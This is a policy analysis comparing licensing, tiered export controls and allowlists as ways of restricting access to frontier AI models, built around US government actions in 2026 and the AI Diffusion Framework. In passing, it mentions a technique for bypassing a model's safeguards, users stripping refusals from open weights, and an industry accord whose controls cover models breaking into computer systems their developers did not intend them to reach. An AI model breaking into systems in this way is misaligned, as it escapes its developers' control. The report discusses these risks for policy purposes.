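# Comparing licensing, tiered export controls and allowlists for advanced AI models

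## What is being compared

In the summer of 2026 the United States government restricted access to one generation of AI models in three ways: it required an export licence for two models made by Anthropic, reviewed new models before their general release, and approved lists of organisations that could use a model while everyone else waited. Each of these is an access regime, a set of rules for who may use or hold an advanced AI model and on what terms. The regimes can be compared because the models had similar capabilities and the government acted on them within a few weeks, so differences in the technology explain little of the difference in results. But officials applied the restrictions in combination, mainly to two companies and for days or weeks at a time, so the events alone do not show which rule had which effect.

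Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates the export controls from 12 to 30 June. While these were still in force, on 26 June, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models to around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined GPT-5.6, and by 8 July the administration had lifted the limits on the models, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

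### Models, weights and hosted access

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the best in existence at the time. The definition is relative, so a model drops out of the class when better ones appear. A government regulating frontier models therefore needs a measurable threshold and someone to keep it current. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), left the decision about what counts as a frontier model to the director of the National Security Agency, based on classified tests of cyber capability.

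Developers train such a model by running a program that adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model's outputs fit the training material. The weights are stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone who has the files can run and alter the model. Most customers of OpenAI or Anthropic never receive these files. They have hosted access, meaning that the model runs on the provider's servers and customers reach it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model and receive its outputs.

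Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The term refers only to the weights. In their taxonomy of AI openness, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) treat compute, data, source code, model weights and system prompts (a provider's standing instructions to the model) as separate components, and a developer can open one and keep the rest closed.

Open-weight models matter even to a regime that never mentions them, because they can serve as substitutes, meaning models of similar capability that the regime does not cover. How well they substitute is disputed. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* takes the open-weight model Kimi K3 as a sign that the gap to the leading closed models may now be quarters rather than years. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also describes a sharply narrower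 gap, but says the most advanced ability to exploit software flaws remains limited to closed models for now.

### Restricting a service and restricting a file

A provider that hosts a model can ask who the customer is, monitor and refuse requests, change the model overnight, or close the account. *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (Chicago Policy Review, 2026) contrasts this with arms sales, since a fighter aircraft changes little after delivery, while the provider of a hosted model can keep changing what the model does and for whom. For example, in June 2026 Anthropic shut off both models for all customers on the day the government's order arrived, because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Before restoring Fable 5, it added a filter that, by Anthropic's own figures, blocks the bypass technique behind the dispute in over 99% of cases.

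If a model is distributed as a file, any restriction has to work before the transfer. Once the file is published, nobody can recall it, because the copies are on machines that neither the developer nor the government controls. The people who have them can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. A government can still forbid publication, and the threat of prosecution may deter some people from passing copies on.

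Hosting also lets a provider offer several versions of one set of weights. For example, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Anthropic's cybersecurity programme, Project Glasswing. A rule for hosted models therefore has to specify whether it covers the weights, one version, or a particular customer's use of that version. The distinction matters much less once the weights are published, because a skilled user can remove the safeguards.

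Controlling access to a model offered as a service also has gaps. Users who lose access keep the outputs they already have, including any attack code, and may have used them to train another model, which is called distillation. Some users gain access under false identities.

The form of access affects whether a government has the power to make a rule, as well as how well the rule works. Export law developed around things that someone ships or transmits. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, had earlier advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. In June 2026 the Commerce Department nonetheless treated access to a hosted model as an export. In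 Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, lawyers at Mayer Brown said that both this step and the claim of jurisdiction over an AI model as such were novel.

### Three regimes and a baseline

Under licensing, a developer must get an authority's approval before building or releasing a model. Under tiered export controls, a government sorts countries or persons into groups with different rights to receive a technology. Under an allowlist, a provider serves only the users on an approved list.

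Licensing applies to the model, whereas an export licence permits a particular transfer to a particular recipient and is therefore a form of export control. The developer's domestic customers may not need an export licence.

Measures are better classified by what they require, and of whom, than by their names, because actual measures can fit more than one of these categories. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted a list of named organisations from the export licence requirement for Mythos 5, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. After that, the export control worked much like an allowlist. Executive Order 14409 disclaims any mandatory licensing, but Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) describes the resulting arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system.

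The baseline is what would happen without the regime. The developer of a frontier model would decide when to release it, to whom, and with which safeguards. Some developers have restricted access voluntarily. RUSI traces staged release back to 2019, when OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in steps and shared it with selected partners, and Anthropic had confined Mythos 5 to a small group before any official intervened. Existing laws would also still apply. The United States has no single comprehensive federal statute on AI, as Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) notes, but several states have enacted their own, and breaking into a computer is a crime whatever tool the intruder uses.

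How much credit or blame a regime receives depends on the baseline. Suppose a developer would have admitted 50 organisations on its own, and a government allowlist admits 40 of them. The allowlist has excluded only the other ten. Everyone else would have had no access anyway, so the allowlist should not be credited with keeping the model from misusers among them or blamed for what honest users among them went without.

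Real baselines are harder to establish. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company began with a limited preview at the government's request and did not want such a process to become the long-term default. If OpenAI would otherwise have released the models to everyone on 26 June, the restriction delayed access for excluded users by about 12 days. If it would have phased the release anyway, the restriction caused less delay, and no one outside the company can tell how much less.

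### Six questions for describing a regime

An analyst can compare unlike regimes by asking the same six questions about each. All six have answers for drug approval in the United States, but almost none do for the baseline.

| Question | Drug approval in the United States | Baseline for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Who must ask? | The company that wants to sell the drug | Nobody |
| For what? | Permission to market a new drug for a stated use | No permission needed |
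| Who decides? | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The developer |
| By what test? | Substantial evidence that the drug works, and evidence that it is safe enough for that use | The developer's own policy |
| How long does it take? | The FDA aims for about ten months in a standard review of a wholly new drug and six in a priority review, after a 60-day check of the application; the trials beforehand take years | As long as the developer chooses to test |
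| What follows a breach? | Seizure of the drug, court orders against its sale, prosecution | No penalty for release as such; general law covers crimes and harm |

Whoever must apply for permission has to do the paperwork. In drug approval, the seller applies, so patients do not have to. An allowlist can put this burden on users, who have to show that they should be on the list.

The reach of a licensing regime depends on what applicants seek approval for. The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, but doctors may lawfully prescribe it for others, so approval controls entry to the market and leaves much of the drug's later use to doctors. Approving an AI model for release would likewise leave much of its later use outside the regulator's control. Unlike an approved drug, which keeps its formula, a hosted model may change soon after approval, for example by getting a new filter. The rules therefore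 have to specify which changes require a new application, a problem with no close parallel in medicine.

A developer that picks its own early customers is acting within the baseline, but the same list of customers becomes a regime when a government picks them. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that this had happened for new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

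If the test is secret, developers cannot predict the result and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat two companies alike. RUSI contrasts the classified American threshold with the powers of the European Union's AI Office, which may demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them on a published statutory basis.

Delay matters more for AI models than for medicines. If open-weight models trail the best closed models by only a few quarters, a ten-month review of a closed model could last longer than its lead over them.

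The comparison of what happens after a breach should cover informal consequences as well as written penalties. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The pre-release review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary and carries no penalty, but lawyers at HSF Kramer argue that the possibility of sudden export controls makes it risky for a developer to stay out.

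### Why compare a few whole regimes

A handful of whole regimes is closer to the choice policymakers face than every possible combination of answers to the six questions, and is small enough for a reader to check. If each question had only three possible answers, there would be 729 regimes. Assessing each under four sets of outside conditions would take 2,916 judgements, most of them about arrangements that no government has tried or is likely to try. Legal powers also come in packages. A government that uses export-control law gets an agency, a definition of "foreign person", an application procedure and a scale of penalties, and would often need new legislation to replace any one of these.

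The drawback of comparing whole regimes is that assumptions about costs, participation and enforcement all change together when one regime replaces another. If licensing scores better than export control, the reason might be cheaper compliance, wider acceptance among developers or fewer misusers gaining access, and the total score alone is not enough to determine which.

American customers lost Fable 5 for more than two weeks after the June order because it took effect immediately and there was no nationality check. Treating that loss as an effect of export controls in general would be misleading. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that another export control, BIS's November 2026 rule on remote use of advanced chips, gives existing providers 90 days from its effective date to obtain a licence. With 90 days'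 notice, Anthropic might have built a nationality check and kept its American customers connected throughout, but any foreign misuser would also have had 90 more days with the model. Because the notice would have changed both the disruption to customers and the enforcement, only a scenario that holds one of them constant can show the effect of the other.

### The order of the work

A comparison has six steps, and their order matters. A cost figure means little until it is clear who must ask permission for what. An analyst who fixes the scenarios before scoring also has less room to pick conditions that favour the option they prefer.

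1. **Describe.** Answer the six questions for each regime and for the baseline, and record where practice departs from the written rule.
2. **Estimate.** Put figures or ranges on each regime's costs, on participation (which developers, suppliers and states accept the rules) and on the enforcement rate (the share of would-be misusers whom the regime keeps from the model).
3. **Build scenarios.** A scenario is one stated combination of outside conditions, the same for every regime. An important condition is when a substitute will arrive, because that fixes the denial window, the time between a model's restriction and the substitute's arrival.
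4. **Score.** Work out how each regime does in each scenario, always as a difference from the baseline.
5. **Test.** Vary the doubtful estimates and see whether the ranking changes. A ranking that flips when one guess moves slightly is weak ground for a policy.
6. **Choose.** Work out each regime's regret, which is how much worse it does in a scenario than the best choice for that scenario. A policymaker who cannot tell which scenario is coming may prefer a regime that is never far behind to one that wins in a single case and fails badly in the others.

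## Describing a licensing regime

Two of the six questions have simple answers under licensing. The developer must ask for permission, and a public authority decides before the developer may go ahead. The other four are design choices: what the licence covers, what test the authority applies, how long it may take, and what happens to a developer that goes ahead without permission. Congress has never passed a licensing law for AI models, so the American evidence comes from proposals and one executive order of June 2026, which critics call licensing and the administration calls voluntary.

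### What the licence covers

An authority can license a model, the company that develops it, or a particular use of it.

Licensing the model comes closest to drug approval. The authority examines the product that people will use, so a finding that it can write working attack code bears directly on whether to allow its release. But Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, observed that developers were already updating model weights almost weekly, with some updates adding features and others resembling bug fixes. Requiring a licence for every update would delay routine repairs, but exempting all updates would let a developer win approval for a mild version and then change it.

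Licensing the developer avoids that problem. A bank regulator charters a bank and then lets it make its own loans. Similarly, an AI authority could examine a company's security, testing and management, then let it release its own models. Ball does not propose a government licence, but he argues that it is better to regulate the company than the model, an approach known as entity-based regulation. This would cover all of a firm's models, including those it uses only internally, as well as its research practices and internal processes. But under a pure developer licence, a well-run company could still release a dangerous model that nobody outside the company had examined.

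A regime can license particular uses of a general-purpose model instead of the model itself, so that the requirements apply where a specific harm could occur. For example, a hospital might need a licence before using a model to recommend treatments to patients. Ball does not oppose rules of this kind, but he thinks they easily become onerous and are not enough by themselves. They are least effective against deliberate misuse, because someone who plans to break into a computer network will not apply for a licence.

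### Setting the threshold

A licensing law also needs a threshold, or it would apply to every student who trains a small model.

Computing power is the easiest measure to apply early, because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before starting it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded, required reporting for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25. Such thresholds go out of date. Ball put the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency at about 400%, so a developer needs about a fifth as much computing power a year later for the same result. A capability that took 10^26 operations would then take about 2 × 10^25, well under Biden's threshold. A fixed threshold also covers more firms over time, as smaller companies begin to train models that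 are large by old standards but no longer at the frontier. Ball adds that several thresholds would not have covered the first reasoning models, which owe much of their ability to further training after the main run.

Measured capability is closer to what worries governments. A test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws will catch an efficient model as well as an expensive one. But testing requires a trained model, so a developer cannot be sure before training whether it will need a license. The result also depends on the testers' skill, since a model that fails a task may complete it when given different instructions.

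Company size, measured for example by revenue or research spending, is the simplest of the three to verify, and it spares small firms the paperwork. It also follows from Ball's reason for concentrating on frontier developers, which is that there are few enough for a government to track without a large new bureaucracy. But a model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue. A small company with an efficient method could build a dangerous model without a license, and a large company would need one even for harmless models.

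A law can combine these measures. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) suggests that officials keep their detailed tests classified but publish a screen based on computing power or capability, so developers know whether they face a review. Export rules have long worked this way. They gave the key length at which encryption software needed a licence and the performance at which a chip needed one, while the government kept its own assessment methods secret.

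### Approval before training or before release

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case for licensing frontier models. They argued that licensing might become justified if models began to pose risks to public safety above a high threshold of severity. A government could require a deployment licence before a developer makes a new frontier model widely available, as companies in other high-risk industries need for their products. It could also require permission earlier, before training, through a development licence.

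The main reason for adding a development licence as an earlier stage was the risk of theft or leaks. A model's weights could be stolen or leaked before the developer applied to release it, and a deployment licence would then have protected nobody. The suggested conditions for a development licence include security measures against theft, registers of risks and safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. Because these conditions mostly govern how a company works, the licence would in practice be largely a licence for the developer.

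The stage at which a licence is required also limits which thresholds the authority can use. Before training, the authority has only a plan to examine, so it must rely on computing power, the developer's record and forecasts of the model's capabilities. Before release, it can test the finished model, but the developer has already paid for training and may already be using the model internally. For open-weight models, release is also the last point at which refusing a licence can work.

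The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued against such proposals in 2023 in *Licensing Is Neither Feasible Nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks*. They thought licensing infeasible because the cost of training a model with a given capability keeps falling, so an authority would have to police more and more people who could build one. They also thought it would be ineffective, partly because it would concentrate the market. If a few licensed companies supply the models inside thousands of products, a flaw in one model affects every product that uses it.

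The feasibility objection is much stronger against permanent control than against a short delay. At any given time, only a handful of companies can build the most capable models, few enough for an authority to supervise. But the authority cannot keep the same capability scarce once others can afford it or can download a substitute. A licence therefore creates a denial window, whose value depends on how long it lasts and what defenders do in that time. The objection about concentration holds even for a short delay if only large companies can afford to apply for a licence.

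In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Neel Guha and colleagues compared licensing with disclosure, registration and auditing. Disclosure requires a developer to publish information, registration requires it to give the government information, and auditing requires it to let someone check its claims. Only licensing requires the developer to wait for a decision before release. They concluded that all four face problems of technical or institutional feasibility. For instance, auditors need agreed standards, just as a licensing authority does to grant or refuse a licence. A policymaker who rejects licensing because nobody can yet measure AI risk well should expect the same difficulty with audits, though a mistaken audit that does not delay release harms the developer less than a mistaken refusal.

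### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 after his administration disagreed internally over how far it should go. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a plan that an early draft would have made mandatory. Trump declined to sign a later draft that gave the government 90 days of access to each model, and the version he signed allows up to 30 days.

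Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates these models after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still under development is likely to meet the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under confidentiality and security rules, and can work with officials to select the "trusted partners" who receive the model early.

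The 30 days end when the model is released to those partners. News reports, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), describe them as ending at public release, which comes later. The order sets no date for public release and gives officials no part in deciding it. The end of Section 3 disclaims preclearance and permitting requirements as well as mandatory licensing.

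The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said that a voluntary review could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short to find the risks. It also said that the reviewing agencies would become a target for hackers because they would collect sensitive details about many models. The order provided no new money for the work. Its test covers only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

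### The release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI described its plans for GPT-5.6 and the models' capabilities to the government before the framework existed. At officials' request, it began with a limited preview on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that day that the company was launching in "limited preview instead of the open access launch we were planning on". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes both OpenAI and Altman. If Altman's account is accurate, OpenAI would otherwise have released the models generally that day, and the government's request accounts for the whole delay until clearance in July. Altman had an interest in blaming the government, but no one in the administration appears to have contradicted him.

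De Mooy describes the process in those weeks as informal, with no published criteria, no fixed timetable and no legal basis beyond government pressure. The framework was supposed to supply at least some of these. Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline, and a White House official confirmed this to reporters without giving details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would begin to use it.

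CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September. By then a coalition of groups from the left and the right was asking for its publication. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) noted that the White House had largely left open-source developers out when it previewed the document to companies. This matters for competition because developers that know the rules can plan their tests and launch dates around them. In mid-October Conner still listed as open questions which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

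### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that a series of steps has together created a licensing regime in the US, though no single step did. In his view, the president now determines the standards that models must meet, who gets them early and when companies may release them to the public. The technology journalist Lee (2026) had reached the same view by 29 June in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, after the request to OpenAI showed that the government was not singling out Anthropic. The administration says it works closely with industry, in contrast to what it calls Biden's top-down approach.

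The six questions allow a more exact test than the label does.

| Question | A release licence | Executive Order 14409 as written | GPT-5.6 in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must ask? | The developer | Nobody; developers may volunteer | OpenAI told officials its plans before launch |
| For what? | Permission to release | A ruling on whether the model is covered, and a government review | In effect, general release |
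| Who decides? | A licensing authority | The NSA director on coverage; the developer on release | The administration |
| By what test? | Criteria set by law or regulation | A classified cyber benchmark | Not public |
| How long does it take? | A period set by law | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | About 12 days from preview to clearance |
| What follows a breach? | Penalties, or loss of the licence | Nothing | Unknown |

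The administration is right that the order as written does not create a licence. But the release of GPT-5.6 did not follow the order, which lets officials examine a model before trusted partners receive it. OpenAI's partners already had GPT-5.6 while the public waited 12 days for clearance. During that time the government acted like a licensing authority, though no statute gave it that power.

There is less evidence about what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. Conner infers that the company had taken note of the Commerce Department's export controls on Anthropic, imposed two weeks earlier, and De Mooy thinks developers probably decided that resisting would be worse for them than complying. Both explanations are plausible, but neither author cites anyone at OpenAI who gave that reason. The company also had a Defense Department contract to protect, and its staff may have shared the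 officials' concerns. It would be a clearer test if a developer released a covered model without consulting anyone. If officials did nothing, the system would be voluntary in practice as well as on paper.

The arrangement also lacks the protection that a real licence gives its holder. As HSF Kramer recounts, Anthropic had shown its model to the government before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks, but the government still imposed the export controls. A company with a licence could have pointed to it, and the authority would have needed grounds to revoke it. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) similarly criticises the order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Even some people who want federal rules for frontier AI disliked the design. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier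 Model Releases*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Ball considered this particular regime probably worse than nothing.

This kind of discretion can be abused. In the article for the Center for American Progress, Conner imagines a president who lets one political party have a new model before an election and denies it to the other, or who holds back one company's model while a competitor his family has invested in releases its own. He does not claim that either has happened. He does not oppose all government power over release, and he accepts that the action against Anthropic's Mythos model may have been legitimate. He proposes that Congress hold hearings and pass legislation that sets clear procedures for frontier models and gives the president a temporary power to restrict one. Any restriction, under whatever legal authority, would require public disclosure and allow court review, and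 Congress might be able to override it. Conner would apply the same safeguards to restrictions on open-weight models.

"Executive Order 14409" is too vague an entry for a comparison of regimes. The voluntary review described in the order and the clearance of GPT-5.6 differ in who decides and in what a developer risks by not taking part, so an analyst should score them separately.

### Lighter alternatives

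By the autumn the administration was moving towards self-regulation. On 29 September Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks whether those controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the reports. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models breaking into computer systems in ways their developers did not intend.

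Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, no penalties and no supervising agency. It also leaves open who counts as independent, what auditors must test, and whether anyone will publish the results. The companies choose and pay their own auditors. The accord was still a change of position for the administration, whose former AI adviser, David Sacks, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience" (Eastland, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, Bloomberg).

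The accord gained deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the signatories. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but will find it much harder to judge the quality of the audit.

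The accord has no rules on who may use a model or when a company may release it. A board can still approve a release after receiving a bad audit report. The accord is therefore closer to the baseline than to licensing, and an analyst could treat it as the baseline with audits added.

Some states have made parts of this compulsory. Illinois's SB 315 requires safety audits, and other states require transparency plans and reports of critical incidents. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) adds that California enacted laws in October that create a process for validating AI auditors, which addresses a question the accord leaves open. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would write many of the same ideas into federal law, including internal risk management and independent evaluation. An audit requirement differs from a licence because a developer can release a model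 first and correct problems later, unless the law makes release wait for the auditor's report. Later corrections help little if the developer has published the weights.

Ball proposes a voluntary system of oversight. The government would authorise and supervise several private bodies, each of which could certify that a developer meets a heightened standard of care. Developers that joined would gain protection from tort liability (private lawsuits for damages) when customers misuse their models. Ball prefers several certifiers to one agency because he doubts that a central regulator could adapt fast enough, and because competing bodies would try different methods. Developers might choose the most lenient certifier, so his plan includes safeguards against this.

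The value of protection from lawsuits is uncertain because it depends on how much the lawsuits would have cost. If courts rarely hold developers responsible for what their users do, few developers will pay for certification. Many will join if courts often do, but victims of misuse will then lose a way to get compensation from a company that can afford to pay it. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a stricter version, which thezvi quotes. The government would accredit private organisations to work inside the leading developers and call in federal and state enforcers when a company fell short.

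A shared certifier could also help companies avoid antitrust violations. Companies risk breaking antitrust law if they exchange safety information directly or agree to slow development together, and Ball argues that a third party could pass on the information instead. The risk has since become concrete, because the accord has its signatories meet regularly to set standards and, as Crowell & Moring note, plaintiffs have sued AI companies over alleged coordination on the pace of development.

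### The constitutional question

Requiring developers to get a licence before releasing a model may restrict their speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require official permission before publication. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether model weights are speech, but argues that any regime that licenses them should include First Amendment protections either way.

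The nearest precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), in which a federal appeals panel held that the government could not require a mathematician to get an export licence before publishing the source code of an encryption program. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling, so the decision is not binding. The analogy to model weights is also imperfect, because programmers write and read source code to exchange ideas, whereas weights are billions of numbers that a training program produces and no one reads. However, researchers do publish weights so that others can study them. Hosted models raise a further question, because their providers sell a service and publish no weights.

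If courts treated release as speech, a licensing law could still survive with the right procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a film censor to decide within a short fixed period and to go to court to justify a refusal, and it required the court to rule promptly. A licensing law for model weights could include all three requirements. The clearance of GPT-5.6 involved none of them, and Executive Order 14409 states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

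Calling the arrangement voluntary might not protect it either. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it advised distributors which ones it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court looked at how the system worked in practice and held it unconstitutional. A developer asked to delay a model could make a similar argument, but it would have to show that releasing the model is protected speech and that officials had threatened it. It would also have to be willing to sue the officials who will review its next model.

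## Describing a tiered export-control regime

An export control leaves a developer free to sell at home but restricts who may receive the model abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items, and exporters need a licence to send a listed item to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. Under a tiered control, a chip maker might need no licence to supply a Japanese company but have almost no chance of getting one to supply a Chinese company.

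The US government has applied export controls to AI models twice. The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Framework in January 2025, a week before it left office, and the Trump administration never enforced it. In June 2026, the Trump administration imposed export controls on two models by letter and withdrew the controls 18 days later.

### From goods to hosted access

Export rules fit physical goods well because a shipment has a sender and a destination, and customs officers can open it. Because a buyer may pass the goods on, the rules also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers between holders within a foreign country. When a controlled item reaches someone the government would have refused, officials call it diversion.

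The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. It can count the chips and add up their computing power in a unit called total processing performance (TPP), but they are still easy to divert. The preamble to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites reports that Chinese companies bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries the rules did not cover. BIS gave this as one reason for requiring a licence for every destination.

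Counting model weights is of little use, because one copied file can produce unlimited copies. A control on weights therefore has to govern where holders store the file and how well they protect it. BIS controlled the weights rather than the surrounding software because a model's basic design is often public or easy to reconstruct, while the weights are expensive to reproduce. The control also applied to weights that a foreign company trained abroad using chips subject to American export controls.

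Hosted access is the hardest case because the user receives only the model's outputs. Mayer Brown's lawyers, writing on Mondaq, cite three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export unless the user also receives technology or source code. The Diffusion Framework did not restrict hosted access, so a company in Brazil could have used an American model through an API even though it was unlikely to receive the weights. The June 2026 letter treated such access as an export.

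### Deemed exports

American law also counts some disclosures inside the United States as exports. If a company in California shows controlled technology to an engineer who is an Indian citizen, the law treats this as an export to India. The reasoning is that people take what they know with them when they travel. The ordinary rules do not treat permanent residents of the United States as foreign persons, so an employer has to know an engineer's immigration status as well as their citizenship.

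For a laboratory with a few hundred engineers, this is a familiar task for the personnel department. The task becomes much larger if using a hosted model counts as receiving technology. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that the controlled transfer could then occur with both the model and the user in the United States. An export control would then apply in every American office, university and hospital that employs foreign nationals.

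The Diffusion Framework avoided most of this problem. It required a licence to export model weights, but exempted deemed exports to the permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in favoured countries, including the United States. A foreign engineer at an American AI company could therefore have kept working on the company's models.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

The framework covered advanced chips and the weights of the most capable closed models. The rule's text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), requires a licence to export either to any destination, then relaxes that requirement for some countries. People usually describe the result as three tiers.

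| | Favoured countries | Middle tier | Arms-embargoed countries and Macau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States and 18 others | Most of the world | China, Russia and others |
| Advanced chips | No licence for companies based there, on conditions | Likely approval up to a cap for each country, then refusal | Presumption of denial |
| Weights of covered closed models | No licence for companies based there, on conditions | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

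The 18 are Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Ten of them belong to the European Union, whose other 17 members, including Poland and Portugal, were outside the favoured group.

A company's tier depended on its location and on where it and its ultimate parent had their headquarters, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Dublin did not count as Irish.

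Each middle-tier country had an allocation of 790,000,000 TPP for 2025 to 2027. Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025), in *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis for the research firm Rhodium Group, put this at roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A government that gave the United States suitable assurances could get up to double its allocation. Each buyer could also make small orders without a licence, up to a total of 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s at the same conversion rate.

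Larger amounts of computing power could reach a middle-tier country through data-centre operators that BIS had approved in advance. An operator from a favoured country could place up to 25% of its total AI computing power in countries outside the favoured group, with no more than 7% in any one of them. American operators also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore install 70,000 in Malaysia. That is more than Malaysia's whole allocation, but none of these chips would count towards the allocation.

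Operators from the middle tier could also apply, one country at a time. Their limit in each country started at 633,000,000 TPP in early 2025 and rose to 5,064,000,000 TPP in 2027, or about 320,000 H100s. Their approval also depended on an arrangement between their government and the US government.

The control on weights began at 10^26 training operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). The rule exempted open-weight models, and its conditions for approved data centres did not prevent anyone from intentionally publishing weights. It also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open-weight model. This second exemption amounts to a legal test for substitutes, because BIS would stop controlling closed models once improved open models made them no longer offer anything extra.

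However, the test had a weakness because it compared training operations rather than capability. If a closed model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and an efficient developer matched it with an open-weight model that took 5 × 10^25, the closed model's weights would have stayed under control even though anyone could download an equivalent.

### Security in exchange for chips

The best defence of the tiers is that they gave the United States something to offer foreign buyers in return for better security. Under the framework, a data-centre operator could get far more chips by accepting American conditions. A flat ban or unrestricted sales would give buyers no such reason to improve their security.

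An approved operator had to meet the security standard that the American government sets for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, and have an outside assessor certify this every year. It had to keep covered weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave those machines, so that a thief could not copy the weights unnoticed. It also had to have staff with unescorted access vetted, report its chips to BIS twice a year, and keep its servers in rooms without windows. An operator that broke the terms could lose its approval worldwide.

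Some of these commitments would have been worth having even if China had caught up, since they also protect weights from criminals. But buyers would accept them only while no comparable supplier offered easier terms. The absence of such a supplier is one of five assumptions that Goujon and colleagues found in the framework and in American AI policy more broadly. The others were that chip controls would hold back Chinese chip production, that Chinese AI companies would remain largely confined to their home market, that American developers could protect their investments from copying by rivals, and that demand for energy would grow in line with demand for AI.

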